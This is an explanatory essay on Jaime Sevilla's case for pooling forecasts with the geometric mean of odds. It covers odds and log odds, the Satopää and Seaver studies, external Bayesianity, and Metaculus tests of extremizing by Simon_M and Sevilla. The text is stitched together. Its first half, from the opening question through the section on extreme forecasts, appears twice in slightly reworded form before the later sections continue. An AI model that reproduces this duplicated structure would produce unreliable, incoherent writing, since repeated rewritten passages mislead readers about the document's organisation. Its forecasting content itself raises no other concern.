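# Jaime Sevilla's case for pooling forecasts with the geometric mean of odds

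## What is the geometric mean of odds, and why did Sevilla recommend it?

People who estimate the probability of the same event rarely agree, and anyone who has to act on their estimates usually needs a single number. Forecasters call combining the estimates pooling, or aggregation. The most common method is to take the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean) of the probabilities. In September 2021 Jaime Sevilla, later the director of the research institute Epoch AI, argued for a different default on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He proposed converting each probability to odds, taking the geometric mean of the n odds (the n-th root of their product), and converting the result back to a probability.

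His example was an estimate of nuclear risk. In *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, written for Rethink Priorities, Luisa Rodriguez put the chance of a nuclear war at about 1.1% a year. Rodriguez had averaged four estimates drawn from historical evidence, experts and forecasters, and the highest was more than five times the lowest.

### Odds, log odds and the two averages

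The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A probability of 50% means odds of 1:1, 80% means 4:1, and 10% means 1:9. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above. Rodriguez's four estimates look like this in each form:

| Probability per year | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40% | 1:70 | −4.25 |
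| 2.21% | 1:44 | −3.78 |
| 0.39% | 1:255 | −5.54 |
| 0.40% | 1:249 | −5.52 |

The average of the probabilities is 1.10%, or odds of about 1:90. The product 70 × 44 × 255 × 249 is roughly 195.6 million, and its fourth root is about 118, so the geometric mean of odds is about 1:118, a probability of 0.84%. Averaging the log odds in the last column and converting back to odds gives the same result, since the average is −4.77, the logarithm of 1/118.

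In an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Aggregating forecasts*, Sevilla had treated the geometric mean of odds and the geometric mean of probabilities as rival methods. A commenter there showed him that if you take the geometric mean of the probabilities, the results for an event happening and not happening may not add up to 100%. Suppose Alice gives an 80% chance of rain and Bob gives 99%. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 89.0% for rain and 4.5% for no rain. Scaling these up to total 100% gives 95.2% for rain, which is exactly what the geometric mean of the odds 4:1 and 99:1 gives. If p is each forecaster's probability, the pooled forecast is therefore the geometric mean of the p's divided by the sum of that number and the geometric mean of the (1−p)'s.

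The method fails when a forecast is certain. A single forecast of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the product zero whatever the other forecasts are.

Any mean lies between the lowest forecast and the highest, and sometimes that isn't extreme enough. Another commenter on *Aggregating forecasts* pointed out that if one person is at 5% and another at 3% for totally unrelated reasons, somebody who knew both sets of reasons should be lower than either. The usual correction, extremizing, moves a pooled forecast further from a baseline, normally 50%, by multiplying its log odds by a factor above 1, which is the same as raising the odds to a power. With a factor of 1.5, a pooled forecast of 80% (odds of 4:1) becomes 89% (odds of 8:1).

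Researchers compare pooling methods by scoring the pooled forecasts against what happened. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The log score, in the version used here, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.22 or 1.61. Lower is better on both. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. When an event does not happen, moving from a forecast of 99% to one of 99.9% barely changes the Brier score (from 0.98 to just under 1), but it raises the log score, which has no upper limit, from 4.6 to 6.9.

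### The evidence from forecasting studies

Sevilla relied most on one large study, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014). It derives a pooling formula from a simple model of how experts arrive at probabilities. The formula is an extremized geometric mean of odds, with the extremizing factor as its only adjustable parameter. The researchers tested it on predictions of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 forecasters, and it beat several widely used methods.

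The study's main result, as Sevilla reports it, was that the extremized version had the best Brier score. The plain geometric mean of odds did worse than some of the more complex methods but better than both the average and the median of the probabilities, which supports his choice of it as a default. He also noted in *Aggregating forecasts* that the formula did well even though its statistical assumptions did not fit the real forecasts.

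The factor that minimized the Brier score lay somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921, a wide range that would turn a pooled 80% into anything from 83% to more than 99%. Satopää and colleagues argued that a formula with one parameter is robust against overfitting, which means tuning a method to the quirks of one dataset. Sevilla was less sure, and warned in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (December 2021) that a factor chosen in hindsight carries that risk. The plain geometric mean has no factor to tune, so the risk does not apply to its lead over the average.

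An older experiment found little difference between the two methods. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, put 100 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers, to ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students and their friends. Each person picked the likelier answer and gave a probability that it was right. Seaver pooled each group's four probabilities by several formulas, both before and after its members exchanged views. He used a quadratic score on which higher is better and always answering 50% earns 0.5. With equal weights, the average scored 0.562 before the exchange and the geometric mean scored 0.570. After the exchange, the average scored 0.577 and the geometric mean 0.557. Seaver's analysis of variance found no significant overall effect of the formula. Pooling did help, as individuals working alone scored 0.494, slightly worse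 than always answering 50%.

Sevilla explained the tie by saying that the individual probabilities in this experiment lay between 5% and 95%, where the two methods give similar answers. Seaver actually let his subjects give probabilities all the way to certainty, but his averages fit the explanation reasonably well. Before discussion, the average of probabilities gave the correct answer 55.2% and the geometric mean gave it 59.0%, so neither method was likely to do much better than the other.

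The same experiment did not support extremizing. Seaver also tried multiplying the four people's odds together without taking the root, which is the same as extremizing their geometric mean by a factor of four. The score fell to 0.495. He then tried powers equivalent to extremizing factors from 1 to 10, and the best was 1, which means no extremizing. He thought the members of a group had little information that the others lacked. That would also explain why a factor above 1 helped with a much larger crowd on geopolitical questions, where people are more likely to know different things.

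Simulations reported in a 2012 survey by Allard, Comunian and Renard also favoured the geometric mean of odds, according to Sevilla. He did not discuss a contrary result in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In that test, the arithmetic mean beat the geometric mean of the probabilities and every power mean of the odds, a family of averages that has the geometric mean as a limiting case, however many forecasts were pooled. So in September 2021 the direct evidence on the plain geometric mean of odds consisted of one big study in favour, one small test that ended in a tie, and at least one result against.

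### External Bayesianity

The theoretical argument is about updating on new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, if a piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear when the event will happen as when it won't, the odds triple. A group can pool its forecasts and then update the pooled number, or each member can update first and the group can pool afterwards. A pooling method is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same result.

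Take two experts, one at 10% and one at 50%, and evidence that triples the odds.

- With the geometric mean of odds, 1:9 and 1:1 pool to 1:3, or 25%. Tripling gives 1:1, which is 50%. If the experts update first, they move to 1:3 and 3:1 (25% and 75%), and these pool to 1:1, again 50%.
- With the average of probabilities, the experts pool to 30%, or odds of 3:7. Tripling gives 9:7, which is 56%. If they update first, to 25% and 75%, the average is 50%.

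The experts and the strength of their evidence are the same in both cases, yet the average gives different answers. The geometric mean avoids this because multiplying everybody's odds by three also multiplies their geometric mean by three. Albert Madansky had proposed the underlying idea as an axiom of group rationality in *Externally Bayesian Groups* (1964), a RAND Corporation memorandum. The axiom states that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

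In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest (1984) considered a group whose members each hold a probability density for an unknown quantity and share a likelihood, meaning they agree on how strongly the data favour each possible value. He proved that, under certain regularity conditions, only logarithmic opinion pools make the order of pooling and updating irrelevant. Such a pool raises each member's density to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product into a density. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. For a yes-or-no event, the pool is a weighted geometric mean of the odds. It becomes Sevilla's method when the weights are equal, which is the only choice that favours nobody.

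Extremizing breaks the rule that weights must sum to 1. A factor of 1.5 makes the weights sum to 1.5, so evidence that should triple the pooled odds multiplies them by 3 to the power 1.5, or about 5.2. The theorem therefore supports the plain geometric mean, but the extremized version scored best in the geopolitical study.

The other consequence is that uniqueness does not carry over to a single yes-or-no event, the case Sevilla was writing about, because the median also passes the test. With three forecasters at 10%, 50% and 80%, the median is 50%, and tripling its odds gives 75%. Tripling each forecaster's odds first gives 25%, 75% and 92%, and the median is again 75%. Sevilla's claim that only the geometric mean of odds has this property is too strong here, though the average still fails.

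Sevilla did not rely heavily on this argument and gave it less weight than the geopolitical study, because the average has attractive properties of its own and it is unclear which properties matter most. Critics have doubted that external Bayesianity is desirable at all.

### Extreme forecasts

Sevilla's remaining argument is that averaging probabilities loses information when somebody gives a very low or very high probability. He imagined an outsider who puts an event at around 10% and an insider with privileged information who thinks it far less likely. If the insider says 0.1%, the average of the two is 5.05%. If the insider instead says 0.01%, which needs about ten times as much evidence to support it, the average only falls to 5.005%, so the insider's extra knowledge barely changes the result.

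The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second. When one of two forecasters divides their odds by ten, the pooled odds fall by a factor of the square root of ten, a little over three. If one of ten forecasters made the same change, the pooled odds would fall by about a fifth.

Sensitivity to extreme forecasts is useful only if those forecasts are well founded. A careless forecast of 0.01% moves the pooled result as much as an informed one. Sevilla acknowledged that noisy forecasts could be a reason to want less sensitivity, but he thought such situations uncommon and "somewhat contrived". I think he dismissed the problem too quickly for crowds of strangers, where a few people often enter 1% or 99% without much thought.

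## What is the geometric mean of odds, and why did Sevilla recommend it?

People who estimate the probability of the same event seldom agree, and anyone who has to act on their estimates usually needs a single number. Forecasters call combining the estimates pooling, or aggregation. The most common method is to take the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. In September 2021, Jaime Sevilla, later the director of the research institute Epoch AI, argued for a different default on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He proposed converting each probability to odds, taking the geometric mean of the odds (the n-th root of the product of n odds), and converting the result back to a probability.

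Sevilla's example came from nuclear risk. In Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, Luisa Rodriguez drew on historical evidence, experts and forecasters to put the chance of a nuclear war at about 1.1% a year. Rodriguez got that figure by averaging four estimates, the highest of which was more than five times the lowest.

### Odds, log odds and the two averages

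The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A probability of 50% means odds of 1:1, 80% means 4:1, and 10% means 1:9. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above. Rodriguez's four estimates look like this in each form:

| Probability per year | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40% | 1:70 | −4.25 |
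| 2.21% | 1:44 | −3.78 |
| 0.39% | 1:255 | −5.54 |
| 0.40% | 1:249 | −5.52 |

The average of the probabilities is 1.10%, or odds of about 1:90. To find the geometric mean of odds, we take the fourth root of 70 × 44 × 255 × 249 (roughly 195.6 million), which is about 118. This gives pooled odds of 1:118, a probability of 0.84%. Averaging the last column gives −4.77, the logarithm of 1/118, because averaging log odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds.

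Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, instead of the odds, can give results that don't add up to 100%. Sevilla had treated the two as rival methods in *Aggregating forecasts*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter showed him the problem. Suppose Alice gives an 80% chance of rain and Bob gives 99%. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 89.0% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which don't add up to 100%. Scaling both up by the same factor until they do gives 95.2% for rain, the same result as the geometric mean of the odds 4:1 and 99:1. If p is each forecaster's probability, the pooled probability is the geometric mean of the p's divided by the sum of that number and the geometric mean of the (1−p)'s.

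The method fails when a forecaster is certain. A single forecast of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the product of the odds zero regardless of the other forecasts.

Any mean lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, which is sometimes not extreme enough. Another commenter on *Aggregating forecasts* pointed out that if one person is at 5% and another at 3% for unrelated reasons, the pooled forecast should be lower than both. The usual correction is extremizing, which moves a pooled forecast further from a baseline, normally 50%. It multiplies the log odds by a factor above 1, which is the same as raising the odds to that power. With a factor of 1.5, odds of 4:1 become 8:1, and a pooled forecast of 80% becomes 89%.

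Researchers compare pooling methods by scoring the pooled forecasts against what happened. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The log score, in the version that Sevilla and his commenters used, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.22 or 1.61. Lower is better on both. The log score penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong forecast more heavily. When an event fails to happen, moving from a forecast of 99% to one of 99.9% barely changes the Brier score (from 0.98 to just under 1), but it raises the log score from 4.6 to 6.9, and the log score has no upper limit.

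### The evidence from forecasting studies

Sevilla relied most on one large study. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) derived a pooling formula from a simple model of how experts arrive at probabilities. The formula is an extremized geometric mean of odds, with the extremizing factor as its only adjustable parameter. It beat several widely used methods when tested on predictions of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 forecasters.

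In the results Sevilla reported, the extremized version had the best Brier score. The plain geometric mean of odds did worse than some of the more complex methods but better than both the average and the median of the probabilities, which supports his choice of default. He also noted in *Aggregating forecasts* that the formula did well even though its statistical assumptions did not fit the real forecasts.

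The factor that minimized the Brier score lay somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921, an interval wide enough to turn a pooled 80% into anything from 83% to more than 99%. Satopää and colleagues argued that a formula with one parameter is robust against overfitting, or tuning a method to the quirks of one dataset. But Sevilla warned in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (December 2021) that choosing the factor in hindsight risks overfitting. The plain geometric mean has no factor to tune, so this risk does not affect its lead over the average.

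An older experiment found little difference between the two methods. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, put 100 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers, to ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students and their friends. Each person picked the likelier answer and gave a probability that it was right. Seaver then pooled the four probabilities by several formulas, before and after the group exchanged views. He used a quadratic score on which higher is better and a constant answer of 50% earns 0.5. With equal weights, the average scored 0.562 before the exchange and 0.577 after it, while the geometric mean scored 0.570 before and 0.557 after. Neither gap is good evidence that one method is better, since Seaver's analysis of variance found no significant overall effect of the formula. Pooling itself did help, as individuals working alone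 scored 0.494, slightly worse than a constant answer of 50%.

Sevilla attributed the tie to the individual probabilities in this experiment lying between 5% and 95%, where the two methods give similar answers. Seaver let his subjects give probabilities all the way to certainty, but his averages fit the explanation reasonably well. Before discussion, the average of probabilities gave the correct answer 55.2% and the geometric mean gave it 59.0%, so neither method could do much better than the other.

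Extremizing did not help in the same experiment. Seaver also tried multiplying the four people's odds together without taking the root, which is the same as extremizing their geometric mean by a factor of four. The score fell to 0.495. He then searched a range equivalent to extremizing factors from 1 to 10, and the best was 1, which means no extremizing. He interpreted this to mean that the members of a group had little information that the others lacked. Differences in information may also explain why a factor above 1 helped with a much larger crowd on geopolitical questions, where people are more likely to know different things.

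According to Sevilla, simulations in a 2012 survey by Allard, Comunian and Renard also favoured the geometric mean of odds. He did not discuss a test in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on Overcoming Bias, in which the simple average beat the geometric mean of the probabilities, however many forecasts were pooled. The simple average also beat every power mean of the odds, a family of averages that includes the geometric mean as a limiting case. Before anyone turned to Metaculus data, the direct evidence on the plain geometric mean of odds was one big study in its favour, one small study that found a tie, and this result against it.

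### External Bayesianity

The theoretical argument is about how forecasts are updated on new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an event triple if a piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up when the event is going to happen as when it is not. A group can pool its forecasts and then update the pooled forecast, or each member can update before the group pools. A pooling method is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same result.

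Take two experts, one at 10% and one at 50%, and evidence that triples the odds.

- With the geometric mean of odds, 1:9 and 1:1 pool to 1:3, or 25%. Tripling gives 1:1, which is 50%. If the experts update first, they move to 1:3 and 3:1 (25% and 75%), and these pool to 1:1, again 50%.
- With the average of probabilities, the experts pool to 30%, or odds of 3:7. Tripling gives 9:7, which is 56%. If they update first, to 25% and 75%, the average is 50%.

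The average gives different answers for the two orders, even though nothing else changes. The geometric mean avoids this because multiplying everybody's odds by three also multiplies their geometric mean by three. Albert Madansky had explored the underlying idea in *Externally Bayesian Groups*, a 1964 RAND Corporation memorandum, as an axiom of group rationality under which a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

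Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, considered a group whose members each hold a probability density for some unknown quantity. The members must share a likelihood for the data, meaning they agree on how strongly the data favour each possible value. Genest proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic opinion pool is the only family of formulas that makes the order of pooling and updating irrelevant. This pool raises each member's density to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product into a density. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. For a yes-or-no event, the pool is a weighted geometric mean of the odds. With equal weights, the only choice that favours no member, it is Sevilla's method.

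Extremizing breaks the rule that the weights must sum to 1. A factor of 1.5 makes them sum to 1.5, so evidence that should triple the pooled odds multiplies them by about 5.2 (3 to the power 1.5). The theorem therefore supports the plain geometric mean, but the extremized version scored best in the geopolitical study.

The uniqueness also doesn't hold for a single yes-or-no event, the case Sevilla was writing about, because the median passes the test too. With three forecasters at 10%, 50% and 80%, the median is 50%, and tripling its odds gives 75%. Tripling each forecaster's odds first gives 25%, 75% and 92%, and the median is again 75%. Sevilla's statement that the geometric mean of odds is the only method with the property is too strong here, though the average still fails.

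Sevilla did not rely heavily on this argument. He gave it less weight than the geopolitical study because the average also has attractive properties, and it is unclear which properties matter most. Some of his critics doubted that external Bayesianity is desirable at all.

### Extreme forecasts

Sevilla also argued that the average discards information when someone gives a very low or very high probability. He imagined an outsider who puts an event at around 10% and an insider with privileged information who thinks it far less likely. If the insider says 0.1%, the average is 5.05%. Lowering the insider's forecast to 0.01% takes evidence ten times as strong, but it only lowers the average to 5.005%.

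The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% when the insider says 0.1%, and 0.33% when the insider says 0.01%. When one of two forecasters divides their odds by ten, the pooled odds fall by a factor of the square root of ten, a little over three. In a group of ten, the same change by one member would lower the pooled odds by about a fifth.

This sensitivity to extreme forecasts helps only if they are well founded, and a careless forecaster's 0.01% affects the result as much as a careful one's. Sevilla acknowledged that noisy forecasts could justify less sensitivity, but he thought such situations uncommon and "somewhat contrived". A month later, he listed badly calibrated outliers among the exceptions to his recommendation.

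In a comment on the post, Eric Neyman, who works on the theory of forecast aggregation, connected the argument to the choice of score. Suppose someone hears forecasts of 10% and 50% and repeats one of them at random. Their expected Brier score is 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it does not. Reporting the average, 30%, lowers these to 0.49 and 0.09. That is an improvement of 0.04 either way, and no other answer guarantees as large an improvement. Under the log score, the largest guaranteed improvement, about 0.11 either way, comes from reporting 25%, the geometric mean of odds. Neyman did not conclude that the score should dictate the method, and he expected the geometric mean to do better on both scores. He advised asking whether the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters for one's purpose. Someone who cares about that difference has reason to prefer both the log score and the geometric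 mean, while someone who would round both numbers to zero might as well average.

### How much the choice matters, and how sure Sevilla was

The choice of method often matters little. Sevilla simulated 100,000 sets of ten forecasts and pooled each set with both methods. The results typically differed by 0 to 3 percentage points when the individual forecasts lay between 10% and 90%, and by 0 to 18 points when they ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%.

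A small difference in probability can be a sizeable difference in odds. In the nuclear example, the methods give 1.10% and 0.84%, which are less than 0.3 percentage points apart, but the odds differ by a factor of 1.3. Sevilla thought this would probably not matter in a cost-benefit analysis, where expected value depends on the probability, but probably would matter if the pooled number were a starting point for further updating. For rare events, these two uses differ less than he suggested, because expected losses are proportional to the probability, which also differs by a factor of 1.3.

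Sevilla made the recommendation with fairly modest confidence. His impression was that most researchers who had looked into the topic preferred the geometric mean of odds, but he noted that he cited only one study with direct empirical evidence for it, and he called his literature search superficial. He was even more hesitant about extremizing. He had not found a theoretical justification that fully convinced him, and he suspected that its good results might come from fitting the extremizing factor after the fact.

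The post of 3 September drew a long discussion, including a test by the commenter Simon_M on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On 6 October, Sevilla published a second post in response to requests for something more nuanced. It kept the geometric mean of odds as the default but added a flowchart of exceptions, including cases that call for the average or the median. He presented this advice as his best guess and invited commenters to prove it wrong. In December he changed the default in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tentatively recommending that forecasters routinely extremize the average of the log odds. A theoretical result by Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had given him a way to choose the extremizing factor without fitting it to past outcomes.

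## How did the method perform on Metaculus questions?

On Metaculus, people answer questions with probabilities and can revise their forecasts until the questions close. Simon_M wrote a script to download the site's resolved yes-or-no questions, pool the forecasts on each one in several ways, and score the results. The comparison covers 847 questions. The median question had 78 forecasters, far more than the four in each group in Seaver's experiment.

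Simon_M ran every method twice, once with equal weights and once with recency weights, which give more influence to newer forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| Pooling method | Brier, recency weights | Log, recency weights | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.128 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
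| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the median and the average on both scores, with and without weights, but only by small margins. Raising e to the power of minus the log score gives the typical probability (a geometric mean across questions) that a method assigned to the outcome that occurred. With recency weights, this was 69.1% for the geometric mean of odds, 68.4% for the median and 67.6% for the average.

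### Recency weighting

Simon_M took the recency weights from Metaculus. The site ordered the forecasters on a question by the age of their current forecast, oldest first, and gave the nth forecaster a weight proportional to e^√n. With 78 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 2,500 times as much as the oldest, and the newest 11 together have roughly half the total weight.

These weights improved the log score of the geometric mean of odds by 0.039. With the weights, switching from the average of probabilities to the geometric mean of odds improved the score by only 0.022. Even the weighted average of probabilities did better than the unweighted geometric mean of odds. Many people forecast once and never come back, so their old forecasts don't reflect later news.

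Simon_M also concluded from the Metaculus Prediction, the site's proprietary forecast, that weighting forecasters by quality beats weighting them by recency. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.110 and 0.359, but it covered only 722 of the questions, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a later analysis by a Metaculus employee, reports that the algorithm extremized its forecasts as well as weighting people by past performance. Simon_M added that the Metaculus Prediction had been underperforming on more recent questions.

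The simple methods' scores were also closer together on recent questions. A comment on Sevilla's October post compared results on 856 questions with those on the latest 330, using recency weights throughout. On the latest 330, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.090 and a log score of 0.290, compared with 0.091 and 0.294 for the median and 0.094 and 0.310 for the average. Its lead over the median fell from 0.010 to 0.004 on the log score, which is very little to base a choice on. Its lead over the average fell from 0.006 to 0.004 on the Brier score but barely changed on the log score, from 0.021 to 0.020.

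### The geometric mean of probabilities

The best simple method in Simon_M's table was the geometric mean of the probabilities, without the rescaling that would turn it into the geometric mean of odds. Simon_M had included it to correct a bias. Metaculus questions often ask whether some interesting event will happen, and users tended to overestimate the chance. The geometric mean of probabilities is never higher than the geometric mean of odds, so it gives slightly lower forecasts.

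With the geometric mean of probabilities, however, the results for an event happening and not happening may not add up to 100%, as Alice and Bob's forecasts of rain showed. The answer therefore depends on the wording of the question. If two people give an event 1% and 30%, the geometric mean of probabilities is 5.5%. If the question instead asks whether the event will fail to happen, the result is 83.2%, which leaves 16.8% for the event. The geometric mean of odds gives the event 6.2% under both wordings.

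Sevilla tried the reversal on 860 resolved questions, and the geometric mean of probabilities did significantly worse. He regarded that method as a hack for lowering forecasts. His October flowchart still offered it as a correction for crowds with a known bias towards "yes", although he expected that better corrections existed. He withdrew the suggestion after he reran the comparison and the geometric mean of probabilities no longer beat the geometric mean of odds.

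### The dispute over extremizing

Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score when Simon_M used recency weights, but clearly worsened the log score. That factor turns a pooled 80% into 97%. If the event doesn't happen, the log score is 3.5 instead of 1.6, so a few such misses can outweigh many small gains. Sevilla said the result lowered his confidence in extremizing.

Sevilla changed his mind after Neyman suggested a smaller extremizing factor. With a factor of 1.5, the extremized forecast did better than the other methods on recent questions. He concluded that recommending one fixed factor had been a mistake, and that people should look at which factors would have worked on past questions from the same community.

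Simon_M thought this was the wrong conclusion to draw. By Metaculus's own measure, its community had been 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% since. Some extremizing factor above 1 will always improve an underconfident crowd's past forecasts, so finding one afterwards is no evidence that it will help with future questions. Simon_M advised against extremizing the Metaculus forecast from then on.

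Sevilla replied that he had tried only two factors, and that 1.5 also helped on the last 330 questions. He expected a community's confidence to change gradually, which would make recent underconfidence a useful guide. He said that, if pressed, he would put about 70% on a factor fitted to the last 100 resolved questions beating the plain geometric mean of odds on the next 100.

Simon_M then tested that procedure by repeatedly fitting the factor to the previous 100 questions and using it to predict. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the extremized forecast did slightly better, but Simon_M could hardly tell it apart from the plain geometric mean of odds or the median, and offered to bet against Sevilla at his 70%. This test is the best evidence in the exchange because the factor never depended on the outcomes it was used to predict, and it gives little reason to extremize.

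Simon_M also argued that extremizing makes more sense when forecasters cannot see each other's forecasts. Metaculus users can see the community's forecast and may already have adjusted towards it, in which case extremizing has less unshared information to correct for.

### A factor from theory

The factor Sevilla adopted in December comes from Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). They illustrate the need for extremizing with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads should estimate the chance of heads at 2/3. If both see heads, the average of their estimates is 2/3, but someone who knew about both flips would say 3/4, which is 1.5 times as far from the starting estimate of 1/2.

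Their general formula does the same thing with a factor d:

pooled estimate = baseline + d × (average estimate − baseline)

The baseline is the estimate that someone would make before seeing any of the experts' evidence. The right d depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. If they all know the same things, d should be 1. If their evidence is independent, it can be as high as the number of experts. The person doing the pooling usually doesn't know which situation applies, so Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a d that performs tolerably in the worst case. For n experts, they use

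d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

This gives 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, as the group grows.

They measure performance by squared error. Someone with all the experts' evidence would improve on the baseline by some amount, and the aim is to guarantee as large a share of that improvement as possible. With two experts, the plain average guarantees 70.6% of it and the extremized average guarantees 76.0%. With five experts, they guarantee 33.6% and 41.2%.

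The guarantee requires an assumption called projective substitutes, which roughly means that each additional expert's evidence adds less when more is already known. Sevilla found this assumption plausible but not certain for forecasting. The guarantee also becomes very weak for large crowds. With 78 experts, the size of the median Metaculus crowd, it covers only about 3.3% of the possible improvement, compared with 2.4% for the plain average. The proof that no method can guarantee more applies only to two experts, so for larger groups 1.73 has a proven guarantee but may not be the best factor.

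Sevilla also had to stretch the result to use it. Neyman and Roughgarden studied estimates of real-valued quantities, such as next year's economic growth, and explicitly set probabilities aside. Sevilla put log odds into the formula in place of those estimates. Neyman raised three reservations when he saw a draft:

- He doubted that the guaranteed share of the improvement was the right target, and preferred a measure of how far the pooled forecast is from the true odds (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).
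- He thought it unclear what a baseline means when the things being pooled are log odds.
- He argued that the factor should ultimately come from data, with theory only as a guide.

In a comment on the finished post, Neyman added that the best extremizing factor probably depends on how much the forecasters disagree. If they all give similar forecasts, they probably share much of their information, and extremizing makes less sense.

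The baseline can matter as much as the factor. Extremizing a pooled forecast of 25% by a factor of 1.73 gives 13% with a baseline of 50%. With a baseline of 36%, it gives 19%, because the forecast starts closer to the baseline and moves less. The baseline also determines which way a forecast between 36% and 50% moves. A forecast of 45% falls to 41% with the 50% baseline and rises to 52% with the 36% one.

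### Sevilla's December test

Sevilla tried the formula on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, which must have largely overlapped with Simon_M's. These are his results with recency weights:

| Method | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds, theoretical factor, 36% baseline | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Log odds, fitted factor of 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log odds, theoretical factor, 50% baseline | 0.111 | 0.351 |
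| Average of probabilities, fitted factor of 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The version with the 36% baseline did best by a clear margin. It also beat the Metaculus Prediction, which scored 0.111 and 0.361 on the 774 questions that had one. But 36% was the share of these questions that had resolved "yes", which nobody could have known while they were open. Sevilla acknowledged that using it was "in a sense cheating".

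He argued that the share was stable enough for a forecaster to have estimated it from past questions. To check, he resampled 995 resolved questions 100,000 times, and separately tracked the share as questions accumulated. He called both results weak evidence of stability. Resampling cannot detect change over time, because it mixes old and new questions, and a running total responds slowly to a recent shift. Calculating each question's baseline only from questions that had already resolved would have settled the matter.

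The version with a 50% baseline does not have this problem. Its factor came from theory, and it scored almost exactly as well as the factor Sevilla had fitted to the outcomes. But this only partly answers Simon_M. Sevilla already knew that 1.5 worked well on Metaculus questions, and any factor near that value would have looked good on a crowd that had been underconfident. The test could not show whether extremizing would help a crowd that had since become better calibrated.

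### Do log odds win only by being more extreme?

Alex Mennen, who had written a post defending the average of probabilities, had a simpler explanation for the success of the geometric mean of odds. Averaging log odds gives more extreme forecasts than averaging probabilities. If the forecasters in these tests were underconfident, any method that made their forecasts more extreme would have scored better. Mennen therefore expected the advantage to disappear if each method used its best extremizing factor.

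In reply, Sevilla tried extremizing factors from 1 to 3 for each method. The Brier scores tied, and log odds came out slightly ahead on the log score. In the December figures, log odds led on the log score by 0.022 without extremizing (0.370 against 0.392) and by 0.005 with fitted factors (0.350 against 0.355). With equal weights, the lead fell similarly, from 0.029 to 0.008. Mennen's explanation therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the original advantage. It is also consistent with the average of probabilities needing the larger factor.

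The latest 330 questions fit Mennen's account less well. The community had become much better calibrated, yet averaging log odds kept nearly all of its log-score lead over the plain average. This may be because Metaculus calculated its calibration figures for its own community forecast, which was a median, and the plain average of the same forecasts could still have been underconfident.

Neither Simon_M nor Sevilla reported significance tests, so the remaining lead of 0.005 could be noise. Another commenter had suggested repeating the comparison on questions where forecasters disagreed widely, since the choice of method matters most there, but the published tables do not list those questions separately.

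The tests also leave out the most extreme forecasts, because Simon_M's script, which Sevilla adapted, reads forecasts only at whole percentages from 1% to 99%. They therefore don't cover the case Sevilla's original argument relied on, an insider whose forecast might be 0.1% or 0.01%. They also can't show how badly one careless forecast of 0.01% would damage the geometric mean of odds.

### Later tests and Metaculus's current method

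Later work on Metaculus data has mostly examined whose forecasts to count, and when. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* used up to 1,033 yes-or-no questions to compare the whole crowd with the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best past performance, pooling both with a recency-weighted median. The small groups never clearly beat the whole crowd, and the Metaculus Prediction beat both in most comparisons. The analysis did not test the geometric mean of odds, and notes that using it could change the results.

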